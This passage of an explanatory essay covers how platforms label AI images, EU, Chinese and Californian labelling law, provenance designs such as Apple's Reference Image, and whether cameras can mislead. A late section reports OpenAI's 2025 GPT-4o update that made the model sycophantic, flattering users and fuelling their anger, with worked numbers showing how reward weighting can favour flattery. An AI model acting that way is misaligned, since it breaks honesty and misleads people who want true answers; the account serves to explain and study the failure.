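Social media platforms could spare viewers this effort by reading the record themselves and displaying a label. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested how often they do so in *Drowning in AI Slop*. They used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files contained a signal that freely available checkers could detect, such as a Content Credential or a watermark. The researchers posted the files from an empty account on 21 September 2026, and 24 hours later the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

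| Platform | AI uploads labelled | Labels visible without opening the details |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 60% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 100% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 100% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 82% |

The last column comes from a separate collection of 10,722 public posts. On Instagram and YouTube, some labels appear only in a post's description, one or two taps away. If the two Instagram figures are combined (82% of AI uploads labelled, and 60% of labels in plain view), about half of the AI uploads there would have a label visible while scrolling. This estimate is rough because the figures describe different sets of posts.

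Whether a file got a label depended on which tool had made it and where the researchers posted it. Only the files from Google's Gemini received labels everywhere. TikTok did not label either of OpenAI's files, although the researchers found Content Credentials in OpenAI's output. Two months earlier, TikTok had joined C2PA's steering committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

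Labelling seems to be improving. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an earlier test by the publication Indicator, in which YouTube labelled about half of the AI uploads, TikTok a third and Instagram only 14%. The two tests used different tools, so some of Instagram's rise may come from the choice of files.

The researchers also downloaded their posts, where the platforms allowed it, to see which signals had survived. Most of the credentials and other metadata were gone, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's checkers detect were still there, which supports Google's case for putting a watermark in the pixels. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. When someone saves a picture from one platform and posts it on another, the second platform therefore often receives fewer signals than the first did.

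The test used only pictures generated entirely by a model. A phone owner would be likely to post a real photo with one person removed, and the figures don't show how often platforms label those. The platforms' rules for users also differ. TikTok requires people to declare realistic content that they have "significantly edited". Instagram's requirement covers realistic video and audio but not still images, so the woman on the seafront would break no labelling rule there if she didn't disclose the edit.

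Labels were least common on the subjects where a false picture could do the most harm. The researchers examined 500 of the public posts by hand. Of the 43 deepfakes they had found by searching for words such as "war" and "flood", 14 had a platform label. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views. The deepfake counts are small and come from one set of searches. The researchers also counted only fakes they could recognise, so the real share without labels may well be higher.

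### Labels on real photos, and a signature on a false one

Platforms also mislabel real photographs as AI-made. In spring 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began adding "Made with AI" to pictures whose metadata contained standard AI signals. Photographers soon found the tag on real photographs they had only retouched. Editing software could write the same kind of signal whether generative AI had made a tiny repair or created a whole scene, and Meta's tag did not distinguish between the two.

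That July, Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan) describes as a generic tag that links to further details. In September 2024, Meta moved the tag into a menu for pictures that AI had edited but not generated. The new wording no longer implies that the photographer made up the picture. It is also less informative, because the same two words apply whether AI removed a speck of dust or a person, and viewers have to open the menu to see them.

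*Explaining IPTC metadata* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google and Meta read certain unsigned descriptive fields in image files to decide which pictures to label as AI. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that anyone can easily edit such metadata. A forger can clear the field from a fake, and someone who wants to discredit a genuine photo can presumably write "AI" into it so that the platform labels the photo as AI.

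Vít's *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI*, an article for a Czech technology site, reports that photos from Google's Pixel phones can also appear on X with a notice that AI helped to make them, though their owners had only pressed the shutter. Vít blames platforms for reducing a credential, which can describe small processing steps, to a short notice that AI was involved. The article doesn't say how many photos were labelled, and some may have used generative zoom, which would justify the notice. If ordinary shots get the notice too, X has been labelling real photos while missing most of the images of synthetic people that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded.

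Nikon's error was more serious because it affected the signature itself. In 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode of the Z6III, a Nikon camera that signs its pictures. This mode can lay a new exposure over an image already on the memory card. The camera signed the result without checking whether the earlier image had a credential of its own, so Horshack could get a valid signature on a picture the camera had never taken, including one made by AI. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked its certificates.

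A mistaken "Made with AI" tag harms one photographer, who can complain, but a valid signature on a generated picture misleads viewers careful enough to check. Withdrawing the certificate can cast doubt on genuine photographs signed with it, and Golaszewski and colleagues found that it doesn't reliably stop the generated picture from passing verification.

### What people take a label to mean

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested how seeing a correct AI label affects whether people believe a post's claim. The 1,354 participants, from the United States and the European Union, saw a series of social media posts, each with a caption and an image, and judged whether the claim in the caption was true. Both AI-generated and human-made images appeared with true and false claims. One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" on every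 AI image, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

Labels slightly helped people spot false claims posted with AI images, which is what they are meant to do. People recognised these claims as false 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without. But the groups that saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. Together, these groups were slightly worse at telling true claims from false than the group without labels, though this difference only just reached statistical significance.

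The participants seem to have read "AI-Generated" as "false" and its absence as "true", although the label only describes how somebody made the image. With the seafront photo, a viewer who notices an AI label may wrongly doubt that the woman was ever at the sea, and still not think to ask whether somebody had been with her. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't include partly edited photos. A label that named the change ("a person was removed") would make these mistakes less likely.

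Pawelczyk and colleagues tested for the implied truth effect, in which labelling some pictures makes people more likely to believe the unlabelled ones. Concern about this effect led Google to reject simple AI labels. The researchers showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with AI pictures and six with real news photographs, and asked whether the events had taken place. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of the six AI pictures. The labels lowered belief in the pictures that carried them by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in the unlabelled pictures by about a fifth of that amount.

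Google's worry is therefore justified, but the effect was small, roughly 0.05 standard deviations. The extra trust in unlabelled pictures does harm only when they are AI pictures, and by the audit's figures, many AI pictures have no label.

Google's preferred remedy is to vouch for real photographs. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. It showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a genuine agency photo or a close AI imitation. Without a credit line, 47.2% thought the genuine photo was AI-generated. For the imitation without a label, the figure was 45.8%, so people could not tell the two apart. When the agency's usual credit appeared beneath the genuine photo, 42.9% still thought it was AI-generated.

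A credit line is weaker than a verified credential, and many participants probably never looked at it. A prominent notice that a camera took the picture might work better. Participants were also asked directly whether the image was AI-generated and could answer only yes or no, so some of the suspicion may have been guesswork.

### What EU law requires in December 2026

Legislators have tried to close some of these gaps. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide generative AI systems must mark what their systems generate or manipulate in a form that software can read, and must give the public a means of detecting the mark. People who use these systems at work must tell viewers when a picture is a deepfake, and the notice must be visible without special tools.

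The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that these duties don't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, or to platforms that only pass on other people's pictures, although the Commission encourages those platforms to preserve the marks. Google may therefore have to mark the seafront photo, but the woman doesn't have to tell anyone about the edit, and the AI Act doesn't stop Instagram from stripping the mark. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels as one measure that very large platforms could take against serious social risks, but doesn't make them compulsory.

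The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment adopted that summer, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to add their marks, a deadline that has just passed. Pictures made before August need no mark. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published on 10 June (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). A company that declines to sign has to prove in some other way that its marks are adequate and can expect more questions from regulators. The law firm Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), expects the code to become an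 important reference point. The code also offers standard EU icons for AI content, which could replace the different labels that platforms use now.

### A denoised photo, a zoomed photo and an erased person

Whether a phone camera's pictures must be marked depends largely on an exception to the marking duty. Providers need not mark a picture if their system only assists with "standard editing", or if it does not substantially alter the input or its meaning. The guidelines explain these phrases with lists of examples, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

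The European Commission lists noise reduction among the edits exempt from marking, along with sharpening, small colour corrections and the removal of dust spots, as long as they don't change the photo's meaning. Merging eight frames or running a learned noise filter therefore needs no mark.

The condition about meaning causes problems only when the software redraws what it cleans, as when enlargement turned "mail" into "mall" in one of Masud and colleagues' examples. Under the guidelines, a system that makes both minor and substantial changes is exempt only for the minor ones, so the same feature could be exempt for one photo and not for the next. The phone would have to detect when it had changed a word, and if it could do that, it could also have kept the original word.

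The guidelines could be read as either exempting or covering a photo taken with generative zoom. They exempt "pixel filling" for "enhanced clarity", and a manufacturer could fairly describe generative zoom in those words. But they also describe standard editing as work on existing content that "does not involve generating new content", whereas Google advertises "new, detail-rich pixels".

It is also unclear what counts as the input. The exception refers to data that the user provides, which fits someone who opens a finished photo in an editing app. But when a phone applies AI zoom as it takes the picture, the user only presses the shutter. The input could be either the sensor readings or the cropped and merged picture that goes into the model, and the guidelines don't specify which.

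Most cases may depend on the second exception, which concerns meaning. Most viewers wouldn't care about Bhutani's faint pattern on a window pane, but they would care about a wrong letter on a number plate. Samsung's moon processing would probably be exempt, because the result still looks like the moon. Google already labels its AI zoom pictures, so uncertainty about what is exempt matters more for manufacturers that would prefer not to label theirs.

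Erasing the partner from the seafront photo appears to require a mark under the guidelines, which call for one when software removes a person or object in a way that "changes meaning and substance of the content". But the guidelines don't specify whose understanding of the picture counts. The partner may be the most important thing in it to the woman's family, even though a stranger would see a woman by the sea with or without the figure behind her.

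An earlier draft was stricter. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, it listed object removal as a substantive change without that qualification. It also required a mark on black-and-white photos that AI had coloured, which the final version exempts. AI supplies almost all the colour detail in such a photo, so the exemption evidently depends on how much the change matters, as a thoughtful viewer's judgement would, rather than on whether the detail was recovered or supplied.

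That is the better question, but providers have to settle it with software, and an app can't distinguish a partner from a passer-by. The safe course for a provider is therefore to mark every removal, including the litter bin's, which the exception doesn't forbid. But when every removal is marked, viewers learn little about which edits were important, which is roughly how "Made with AI" lost its value.

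The separate rule for deepfakes has a similar gap. The European Commission says that removing a passer-by, for example, may be too minor a change to make a picture a deepfake, depending on the context. A hotel that advertised with the seafront photo might therefore not have to show viewers a visible notice.

The guidelines apply a little more clearly to group photos. They call for marking face replacement and composites that change how a picture represents people or events. Best Take replaces faces, and Add Me arguably makes such composites. In 2025, Google Photos labelled Add Me pictures "Edited with non-AI tools", which seems hard to reconcile with the guidelines if AI does the merging.

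### China and California

China's rules go further than the EU's. Since September 2025 they have required two labels on AI-generated text, audio, images and video, one that people can perceive and one hidden in the metadata. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that the rules penalise both removing labels and labelling human-made work as AI, the mistake that angered photographers in 2024.

They also require platforms to check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers what they find, which the AI Act leaves optional. If the label is missing but the uploader declares that AI made the content, the platform must tell viewers that it may be AI-generated. If the platform has only found traces of AI, it must say that it suspects the content is AI-generated. These graded notices are more honest than a single tag because they show how good the evidence is. For edited photos, however, the visible label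 depends on whether a service "significantly" alters content, so it is as unclear as in Europe whether a zoomed sign or a removed stranger requires one.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50, after an amendment, AB 853, postponed it. It applies to companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio that their systems create or alter, give users the option of a visible one, and offer a free detection tool.

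AB 853 also requires large platforms, from 1 January 2027, to check for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users when it is there, and let them inspect it. Platforms must not knowingly strip this data where it is technically feasible to keep it. The definition of a platform includes mass messaging services as well as social media and search engines. If companies comply, this should repair the biggest break in the chain that Rijsbosch and colleagues found, at least in California. Platforms may find it simpler to make the change everywhere.

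The law won't restore a credential that a screenshot has removed, and users may not inspect the data even when they can. A platform could keep every credential, display a small icon and satisfy the law, while most people scroll past the icon.

In California, makers of phones and other recording devices first produced for sale there from 1 January 2028 must give owners the option of a hidden disclosure and switch it on by default, as far as this is technically feasible. The disclosure must include the manufacturer, the device and the time the content was created or altered. Google's current phones may already do most of this, though Bray found that Pixel 10 owners cannot turn credentials off, and the law refers to giving them an option. The disclosure doesn't have to include how much of a picture came from the sensor, so a phone could fill in a distant sign with invented letters and still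 comply fully with the camera rule by recording the required details.

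## Keeping an unaltered version beside the pleasing one

Another approach is to keep a second, less processed version of the photo, so that people can compare the two. A viewer could then see what a distant sign looked like before the phone invented its letters. A record of which phone took the picture, and when, doesn't show this, and an AI label usually leaves out what changed. The owner still gets a pleasing picture, and nobody has to decide in advance which alterations matter. If an aunt saw both versions of the seafront photo, she would notice the missing partner at once, whereas the label "Edited with AI tools" could just as well refer to the litter bin.

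Google's phones already save a plain picture beside each generative zoom shot. Apple and researchers in Toronto have designed systems for a wider range of photos. Apple wants to help photographers convince sceptical strangers that their photos are faithful, while the Toronto researchers want to let people undo what a camera's AI added.

### How an iPhone makes a Reference Image

Human rights groups wanted something like Apple's feature long before generative AI was common. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that the human rights organisation WITNESS and its partners began building apps for trustworthy photos and video about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. They argued for an "Eyewitness Mode" on every camera and talked to Apple in about 2016, but Gregory says "we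 were too early".

Apple introduced Reference Image in September 2026 on the iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max. In a security paper on the design, Apple (2026) explains why signing a picture either before or after the image signal processor (ISP) isn't enough. Nobody can view the sensor's raw readings until software has processed them, and a signature on the readings doesn't cover that processing. If the phone signs the finished picture instead, an attacker who has taken over the operating system can alter the picture before it is signed, or feed false pixel data into the connection from the sensor. Reference Image therefore signs the raw readings and then processes them on servers that the photographer doesn't control.

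When a sensor first starts up on the production line, it generates its own pair of cryptographic keys. According to Gregory, the sensor never releases the private key, and Apple certifies only the public one.

When the owner switches to Reference mode to take a picture, the sensor restarts in a state that prevents its own software from modifying the readings. The sensor signs the pixel data immediately after capture, before any demosaicing or compression. If someone replaced the data on its way to the phone's processor, the signature would no longer match.

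Some details of a photo, such as the focal length and the boundaries of a digital zoom, come from outside the sensor. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in the phone, adds its own signature to these details. A false value could mislead a viewer about the zoom but couldn't change the pixels.

The time of a photo needs separate protection because the phone's clock can be wrong. While the phone is online, it requests a signed time token from Apple's server every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. The sensor's signature covers this token along with the pixels. Nobody could have had the token before the server issued it, so the photo must be more recent than the token. After the shot, the phone requests a second timestamp, which shows that the photo existed by then.

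If the phone is offline, it can add the second timestamp later, according to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026). The two times can then be far apart. Someone who photographs a rockfall on Saturday during a weekend without reception might be able to prove only that it happened between Friday evening and Sunday night. The Pixel 10 can sign a single time offline, but viewers then have to trust a clock inside the phone.

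The signed data stays on the phone as what Apple calls a secure digital negative. If the owner later chooses to "develop" it, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed to process data without letting anyone see it, including Apple. A commenter on MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* asked why the photo had to leave the phone at all. The upload guards against forgery by the phone's owner. Processing alters the whole picture, so a forger with full control of the phone could slip in a false change at that stage.

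The servers check both signatures and confirm that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong to the same iPhone and that approved software is handling the image. They then do the demosaicing, tone mapping and compression that the sensor did not do, and produce a JPEG. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's assurance that outside experts can examine the software that does this work.

Finally, Apple signs the JPEG with a combination of RSA-3072, a long-established signature method, and ML-DSA-87, a method designed to withstand quantum computers. Apple intends the signature to remain secure for decades.

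The owner now has an ordinary photo to edit freely and a Reference Image to compare it with. The phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the owner restores it. The Reference Image still has some processing. Demosaicing estimates two thirds of its colour values, and tone mapping involves some choice about brightness, but neither step would add craters to a moon or letters to a sign.

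### What the signature proves

Suppose the Reddit user who tested Samsung's moon photos had pointed an iPhone in Reference mode at the monitor displaying the blurred moon. The Reference Image would have shown a blurred moon too, so anyone could have seen that software had added any craters in the ordinary photo. But the Reference Image's valid signature, like a Pixel 10's credential, would not have shown that the camera was pointed at a monitor.

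A forger could generate a picture of a flooded street, display it on a good monitor and photograph it in Reference mode. The photograph would meet the requirement in Apple's paper that a Reference Image "faithfully show what the sensor captured". But the paper opens with a more ambitious purpose, the case where a photograph has to "prove that something actually happened", and this one wouldn't prove that the street had flooded. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers on Hacker News and Reddit raised this objection soon after Apple published the design.

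During development, Apple also uses an AI model to score whether the raw data has the physical characteristics it expects from its sensors. This should help to catch data that never came from such a sensor, but a photo of a monitor might well pass because its data does come from one. Gregory points out that specialist camera apps have looked for photographed screens for some time, and that Apple does not specify in its paper whether its model does so too.

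Reference mode also works only with the main camera, so pictures taken with the iPhone 18 Pro's separate telephoto camera, which has 8× optical zoom, can't have a reference version. Distant signs and number plates are among the subjects most likely to lead a phone to add detail the camera didn't capture, so a Reference Image may be unavailable for the pictures where viewers have most reason to want one.

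Another difficulty is that any edit to a signed file breaks its signature. Newspaper editors routinely crop pictures to fit a page, adjust the exposure and add captions. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* explains that these honest changes alter a file's digital fingerprint, just as dishonest ones do. Apple's design works around this by letting a newspaper publish an edited photo and keep the Reference Image for comparison.

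However, the comparison reveals everything removed in editing. A photographer who blurs protesters' faces to protect them can't publish the proof without exposing them. Showing the Reference Image privately to a picture editor would be safer, but the public would have to trust that editor.

### How far everyone has to trust Apple

Every Reference Image has the same Apple signature, so outsiders can't tell whether two pictures came from the same phone. This protects human rights defenders better than the Leica's record, which included the camera's serial number. But anyone who relies on the picture has to trust Apple's factory certificates, time server, processing and final signature.

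If a forgery gets through, Apple can revoke that picture or every picture from the same sensor, and TechSpot reports that it can do so without looking at the photos. It can revoke all of a sensor's pictures if they drift too far from what such a sensor should physically produce. Apple's system must therefore have some private way to link pictures from the same phone, though outsiders can't. The developers cited by InfoQ also objected that photographers' anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

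Apple keeps the fraud-scoring model secret because publishing it would help forgers. Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, considers this defensible. But if the model wrongly flags a damaged sensor, the photographer may find it hard to challenge the result. Lawyers could raise a similar problem in court. In the Puloka case, the defence expert didn't know which videos the enhancement program was trained on, and an expert on Reference Image might know just as little about the fraud model. Unlike the program in Puloka, which altered the footage, Apple's model only scores the picture.

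Private Cloud Compute has had at least one serious flaw. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* describes how it could have let attackers write files with full administrator rights while a server was starting up, and send data about AI requests to an outside server. Apple paid the researcher who reported it $150,000. The report came before Reference Image launched and didn't concern photos, but the guarantee still depends on the security of the servers that develop the negatives.

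MacRumors reported that at launch, Reference mode was unavailable in China because of regulatory requirements, and iPhone 18 Pro owners in the EU could develop and view Reference Images but not take them. Both China and the EU have passed far-reaching laws on AI labels.

Owners can send a signed picture to other people, who can authenticate it later, according to 9to5Mac. Apple has given developers tools for displaying Reference Images in their own apps, but those tools are for iPhones, iPads and Macs. A court or newspaper can easily get an Apple device, but a relative with an Android phone may have no convenient way to check the picture.

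### A small network that undoes the camera's AI

In April 2026, Masud and colleagues, from the University of Toronto and Samsung's Toronto AI centre, proposed a way to recover roughly what a picture looked like before the camera's own AI altered it. The phone saves a small neural network inside the photo's file, which can later reconstruct the earlier version. The method doesn't involve a special mode or a company's servers.

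The method relies on a moment during capture when the ISP has both the picture that goes into the AI model and the one that comes out. The saved network has two parts. An encoder describes each pixel of the final picture, in its surroundings, with 64 numbers. A decoder takes these numbers and the pixel's position and estimates how much the AI changed the colour there. Subtracting the estimate gives the earlier picture:

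restored picture = final picture − estimated change

The researchers train the encoder and decoder in advance on many pairs of pictures, each pair showing a photo before and after AI processing. They train one version for enlarged photos, another for enlarged text and a third for brightened night scenes, and the camera uses the version that matches the AI it applied. For each new photo, the encoder stays fixed, but the decoder trains for another 1,000 rounds on that photo alone. This extra training gives the network information about what the AI did to that photo.

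The encoder is 127 KB and the decoder 53 KB, for a total of 180 KB at any picture resolution. Both fit inside a standard JPEG or HEIC file, so anyone with the intact file can restore the earlier picture without access to the phone's ISP. Masud and colleagues train the network only to minimise squared error. Where the correct output is uncertain, the network therefore tends to produce a blurry average, which is safer here than a sharp guess.

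AI enlargement changed two letters on one number plate and made an 8 look like a B. The camera's lens had not resolved the plate, so restoring the earlier picture can't supply the correct letters. It does bring back the blur, so people can tell not to rely on the letters in the enlarged picture. On another plate, "GQB" had become "608". Masud and colleagues point out that someone could use such a picture as evidence against the owner of the wrong car.

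When the AI brightened the scene, it destroyed information in the QR code. The earlier picture still contained that information, and the code is readable again in the restored version. In another picture, the method brought back a bag strap that had disappeared during enlargement.

### How accurate the restored pictures are

Masud and colleagues measured accuracy in decibels. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), the formula is

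accuracy in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(1 / mean squared error)

A higher number is better. Every 10 decibels means a tenth of the squared error, and every 3 decibels roughly halves it.

The researchers compared their method with blind recovery, which attempts to reverse the AI processing from the final picture alone, using a much larger network (64 MB). The last column of the table converts the difference in decibels into squared error.

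| Pictures | Saved network | Blind recovery | Error of saved network as a share of blind recovery's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged natural photos | 32.96 dB | 32.25 dB | 85% |
| Enlarged text | 31.26 dB | 27.22 dB | 39% |
| Brightened dark photos | 36.34 dB | 23.04 dB | 5% |

The saved network's advantage over blind recovery is greatest where many different originals could have led to the same final picture. A brightened photo gives little indication of how dark the original was, so blind recovery has to guess. Likewise, the AI can turn text with different amounts of blur into the same sharp letters. For natural photos, blind recovery does almost as well as the saved network, so most of the network's performance there doesn't depend on information about the particular photo.

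An accuracy of about 33 decibels corresponds to a typical error of roughly 2% of the brightness range, but an average error that small can still include a wrong letter. In the researchers' examples, the method restored the text correctly, including the word "mail", which the AI had turned into "mall". But the researchers picked some of these examples by hand and did not report how often the method restores a changed letter.

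The restored picture may also not be close to the raw readings. For natural photos, the researchers treated the output of the Real-ESRGAN version trained for pixel accuracy as the authentic picture and trained their network to recover it. That version avoids most invented detail, but it is still a neural network that enlarges pictures.

The network scored higher than the simpler method of saving the difference between the two pictures as a compressed image. For 12-megapixel photos, the network reached 35.12 decibels, while a difference image of about the same size reached only 27.44. Even a 416 KB difference image reached only 34.67.

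An even simpler approach for zoom is to save the small picture before the software enlarges it, but Masud and colleagues did not compare their network with that option. If the software enlarges the picture fourfold in each direction to make a 12-megapixel photo, the small version has a sixteenth as many pixels, or 750,000. A JPEG could probably store those in a few hundred kilobytes. The network has a clearer advantage for night scenes, where the earlier picture is as large as the final one.

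The extra training took about three seconds per photo on a powerful desktop graphics processor. The researchers did not test it on a phone, where it would probably take longer.

### Marking the pixels that AI changed

An earlier method by Punnappurath and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the saved network, marks the doubtful parts of a picture but doesn't restore them. When the photo is taken, the phone compares the picture before and after AI processing and flags every pixel that changed by more than a set amount. It saves these flags in the file as a mask, a black-and-white map of the photo.

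A mask would have shown a viewer that the AI had redrawn the letters on the number plate, but not what was there before. It also can't distinguish an important change from a trivial one. Sharpened grass might change enough to trigger the same warning as a redrawn letter, and a viewer who sees warnings all over a picture may start to ignore them.

The mask isn't especially small either. When Masud and colleagues saved one with their network, it took up about 220 KB of the 401 KB total. They also tried limiting the network's extra training to the flagged pixels, but this made the restored pictures less accurate.

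### Photos that turn out to matter later

The three designs differ mainly in whom they can convince and how much they ask of the person taking the picture.

| | Reference Image | Saved network | Pixel mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | What the sensor recorded, and roughly when | Roughly how the picture looked before the AI step | Where the AI changed the picture |
| Who can rely on it | Anyone who trusts Apple | The owner, and others who trust the file | The owner, and others who trust the file |
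| Main cost | Uploading the negative to Apple | 180 KB per photo and several seconds of computing | About 220 KB in one test |
| Must the owner think of it beforehand? | Yes | No, if the manufacturer builds it in | No, if the manufacturer builds it in |

Reference mode suits people who know they are collecting evidence, such as a journalist or a tenant photographing a damp wall. It doesn't help someone who takes a casual picture of a street and learns a month later that a car in the background left the scene of a crash. The phone may have kept only a version in which it redrew the number plate.

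Because owners have to turn the mode on, it also can't expose much deception. The woman on the seafront probably wouldn't have used it for a holiday picture. Even if she had, she could have sent her family the edited photo and kept the Reference Image to herself. Her relatives couldn't have concluded anything from its absence, since hardly any photos have one.

The saved network would be available even if the bystander hadn't planned for it, but a sceptical stranger has less reason to believe it. Masud and colleagues did not study how to protect the saved data. As it stands, a forger could replace the network with one that "restores" a different number plate. A phone could prevent this by including the network in the photo's signed Content Credential, although a platform that strips out the credential would probably strip out the network too. The network also reverses only the camera's own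 processing, so it couldn't bring back a partner whom the owner erased afterwards, whereas a Reference Image could if the owner had taken one.

A phone could combine the strengths of these designs by signing and saving each photo before a generative model processes it. Google's zoom already saves the unenhanced version automatically, and Apple has shown how a sensor can sign what it records. Most daytime snapshots wouldn't need a second version, which would limit the storage required. The bystander would then have an unenhanced picture of the number plate, though it might show only that the plate was unreadable.

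## What the cases show about honesty in generative systems

Comparing two versions of a photo can show that software changed an R to an A on a number plate, but not whether anyone was dishonest. The phone's owner only pressed the shutter, the engineers never saw the car, and the phone has no beliefs to misreport. If the altered plate matches a different car, that car's owner may still have to explain the picture to the police.

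### Whether a camera can lie or mislead

On one view, a camera can't be dishonest because it is a tool and asserts nothing. Only the people who show the picture to others can be honest or dishonest about it. A letter invented by the camera would be an error like any other, such as a bathroom scale reading two kilos light, and would matter according to how often such errors happen and how much harm they do.

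The philosopher Jennifer Saul's distinction between lying and misleading supports part of this view. Roughly, people lie when they say something they believe is false in a setting where others may take them at their word. They mislead when they bring someone to a false belief, which they can do with true words. In a story that philosophers often use, men hunting the bishop Athanasius met him without recognising him and asked where Athanasius was. He misled them without lying by replying that Athanasius was not far away, and they hurried on.

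A camera can't lie, because it has no beliefs and can't assert anything, but people can mislead each other through objects. A grocer who sets the shop's scale to read heavy cheats customers without saying a word, because they rely on a shop scale to be accurate. A distorting mirror at a funfair is far less accurate, but it doesn't give visitors false beliefs about their figures because they know what it is for.

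People rely on a phone camera's default mode for accuracy, much as they rely on a grocer's scale. They open it to photograph what is in front of them, and the phone files the result by time and place among thousands of pictures whose content the sensor did record. The manufacturer decides what this mode does and knows how people use it, so it can mislead them even without meaning to. Misleading someone by accident isn't lying, but how much blame it deserves depends on what the manufacturer could have foreseen. Reviewers have now published many examples of garbled signs, so a manufacturer can foresee that its camera may invent letters.

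The distinction also applies to what companies say about their cameras. Samsung's statement that its phones don't paste an overlay onto the moon can be true, but anyone who concluded from it that the phones add no craters would be wrong. Saul argues that deliberately misleading someone is usually no better than lying to them. On that view, literal truth would not excuse the statement if Samsung had meant to mislead, though there is no evidence that it did. Others think that misled people share the responsibility, since Athanasius's pursuers, for example, could have asked another question. But someone looking at a photo can't check further unless an earlier version or a record of the edits survives.

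Defenders of the tool view can answer that once everybody knows phones generate detail, people will no longer trust pictures taken in the default mode, so it will mislead nobody. This may already be happening, since many participants in the experiment by Adena and colleagues took a genuine agency photo for an AI picture. But people who distrust every phone picture will also distrust letters that the lens resolved well, so they would avoid being misled only by giving up the information in the pictures.

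### Pleasing answers and pleasing pictures

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, but had to withdraw it because it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

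OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

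Invented numbers show how a small change in the signals can tip the balance. Suppose training scores each answer from 0 to 1 for accuracy and for approval, and approval makes up a share w of the total. A frank answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The totals are:

frank = 0.9(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.9 − 0.5w

flattering = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

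The frank answer scores higher than the flattering one when w, the weight on approval, is below 0.375. When w is 0.35, the frank answer scores 0.725 and the flattering one 0.705, but when w is 0.40, they score 0.70 and 0.72. Training can therefore start to favour flattery even though nobody wanted it and accuracy still counts for more than approval.

OpenAI's usual tests did not reveal the model's sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model before release liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour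 block a release even when user tests look good.

A phone manufacturer could make the same mistake. The numbers above would apply equally well to two versions of a distant sign, one blurred and one sharp but wrong. Voters who never saw the scene can't penalise a plausible but invented window, and neither can training that rewards only realism. Google and Samsung may not train their enhancement models on customers' ratings, so the similarity is more in the incentive than in the training method.

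Unlike a sycophantic chatbot, which adapts to what one person seems to believe, a camera has much the same settings for every buyer. And people who ask for an edit aren't deceived by it. If the woman on the seafront tells her phone to erase her former partner, she knows that he was there, just as someone who asks for a flattering birthday toast knows that it is flattery.

Sycophancy is a problem when someone wants a true answer and gets a pleasing one instead. This can happen when a person zooms in on a distant sign to read it, but not when they type a request to add clouds to a picture. The clouds may still mislead someone else later.

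### What rules for chatbots imply for pictures

Phone manufacturers have mostly explained their cameras in interviews, support pages and advertising. Two chatbot developers have published much fuller statements of what they mean by honesty. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, and OpenAI's Model Spec is a similar document.

Anthropic applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true. The rules don't apply to performative assertions, which both sides know are not the speaker's own view, such as a persuasive essay that the user requested. A photo from the default camera mode is like a sincere assertion, and clouds added at the owner's request are like a performative one. But the exemption depends on both sides knowing, and an aunt who receives the picture from the owner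 doesn't know that the clouds were added.

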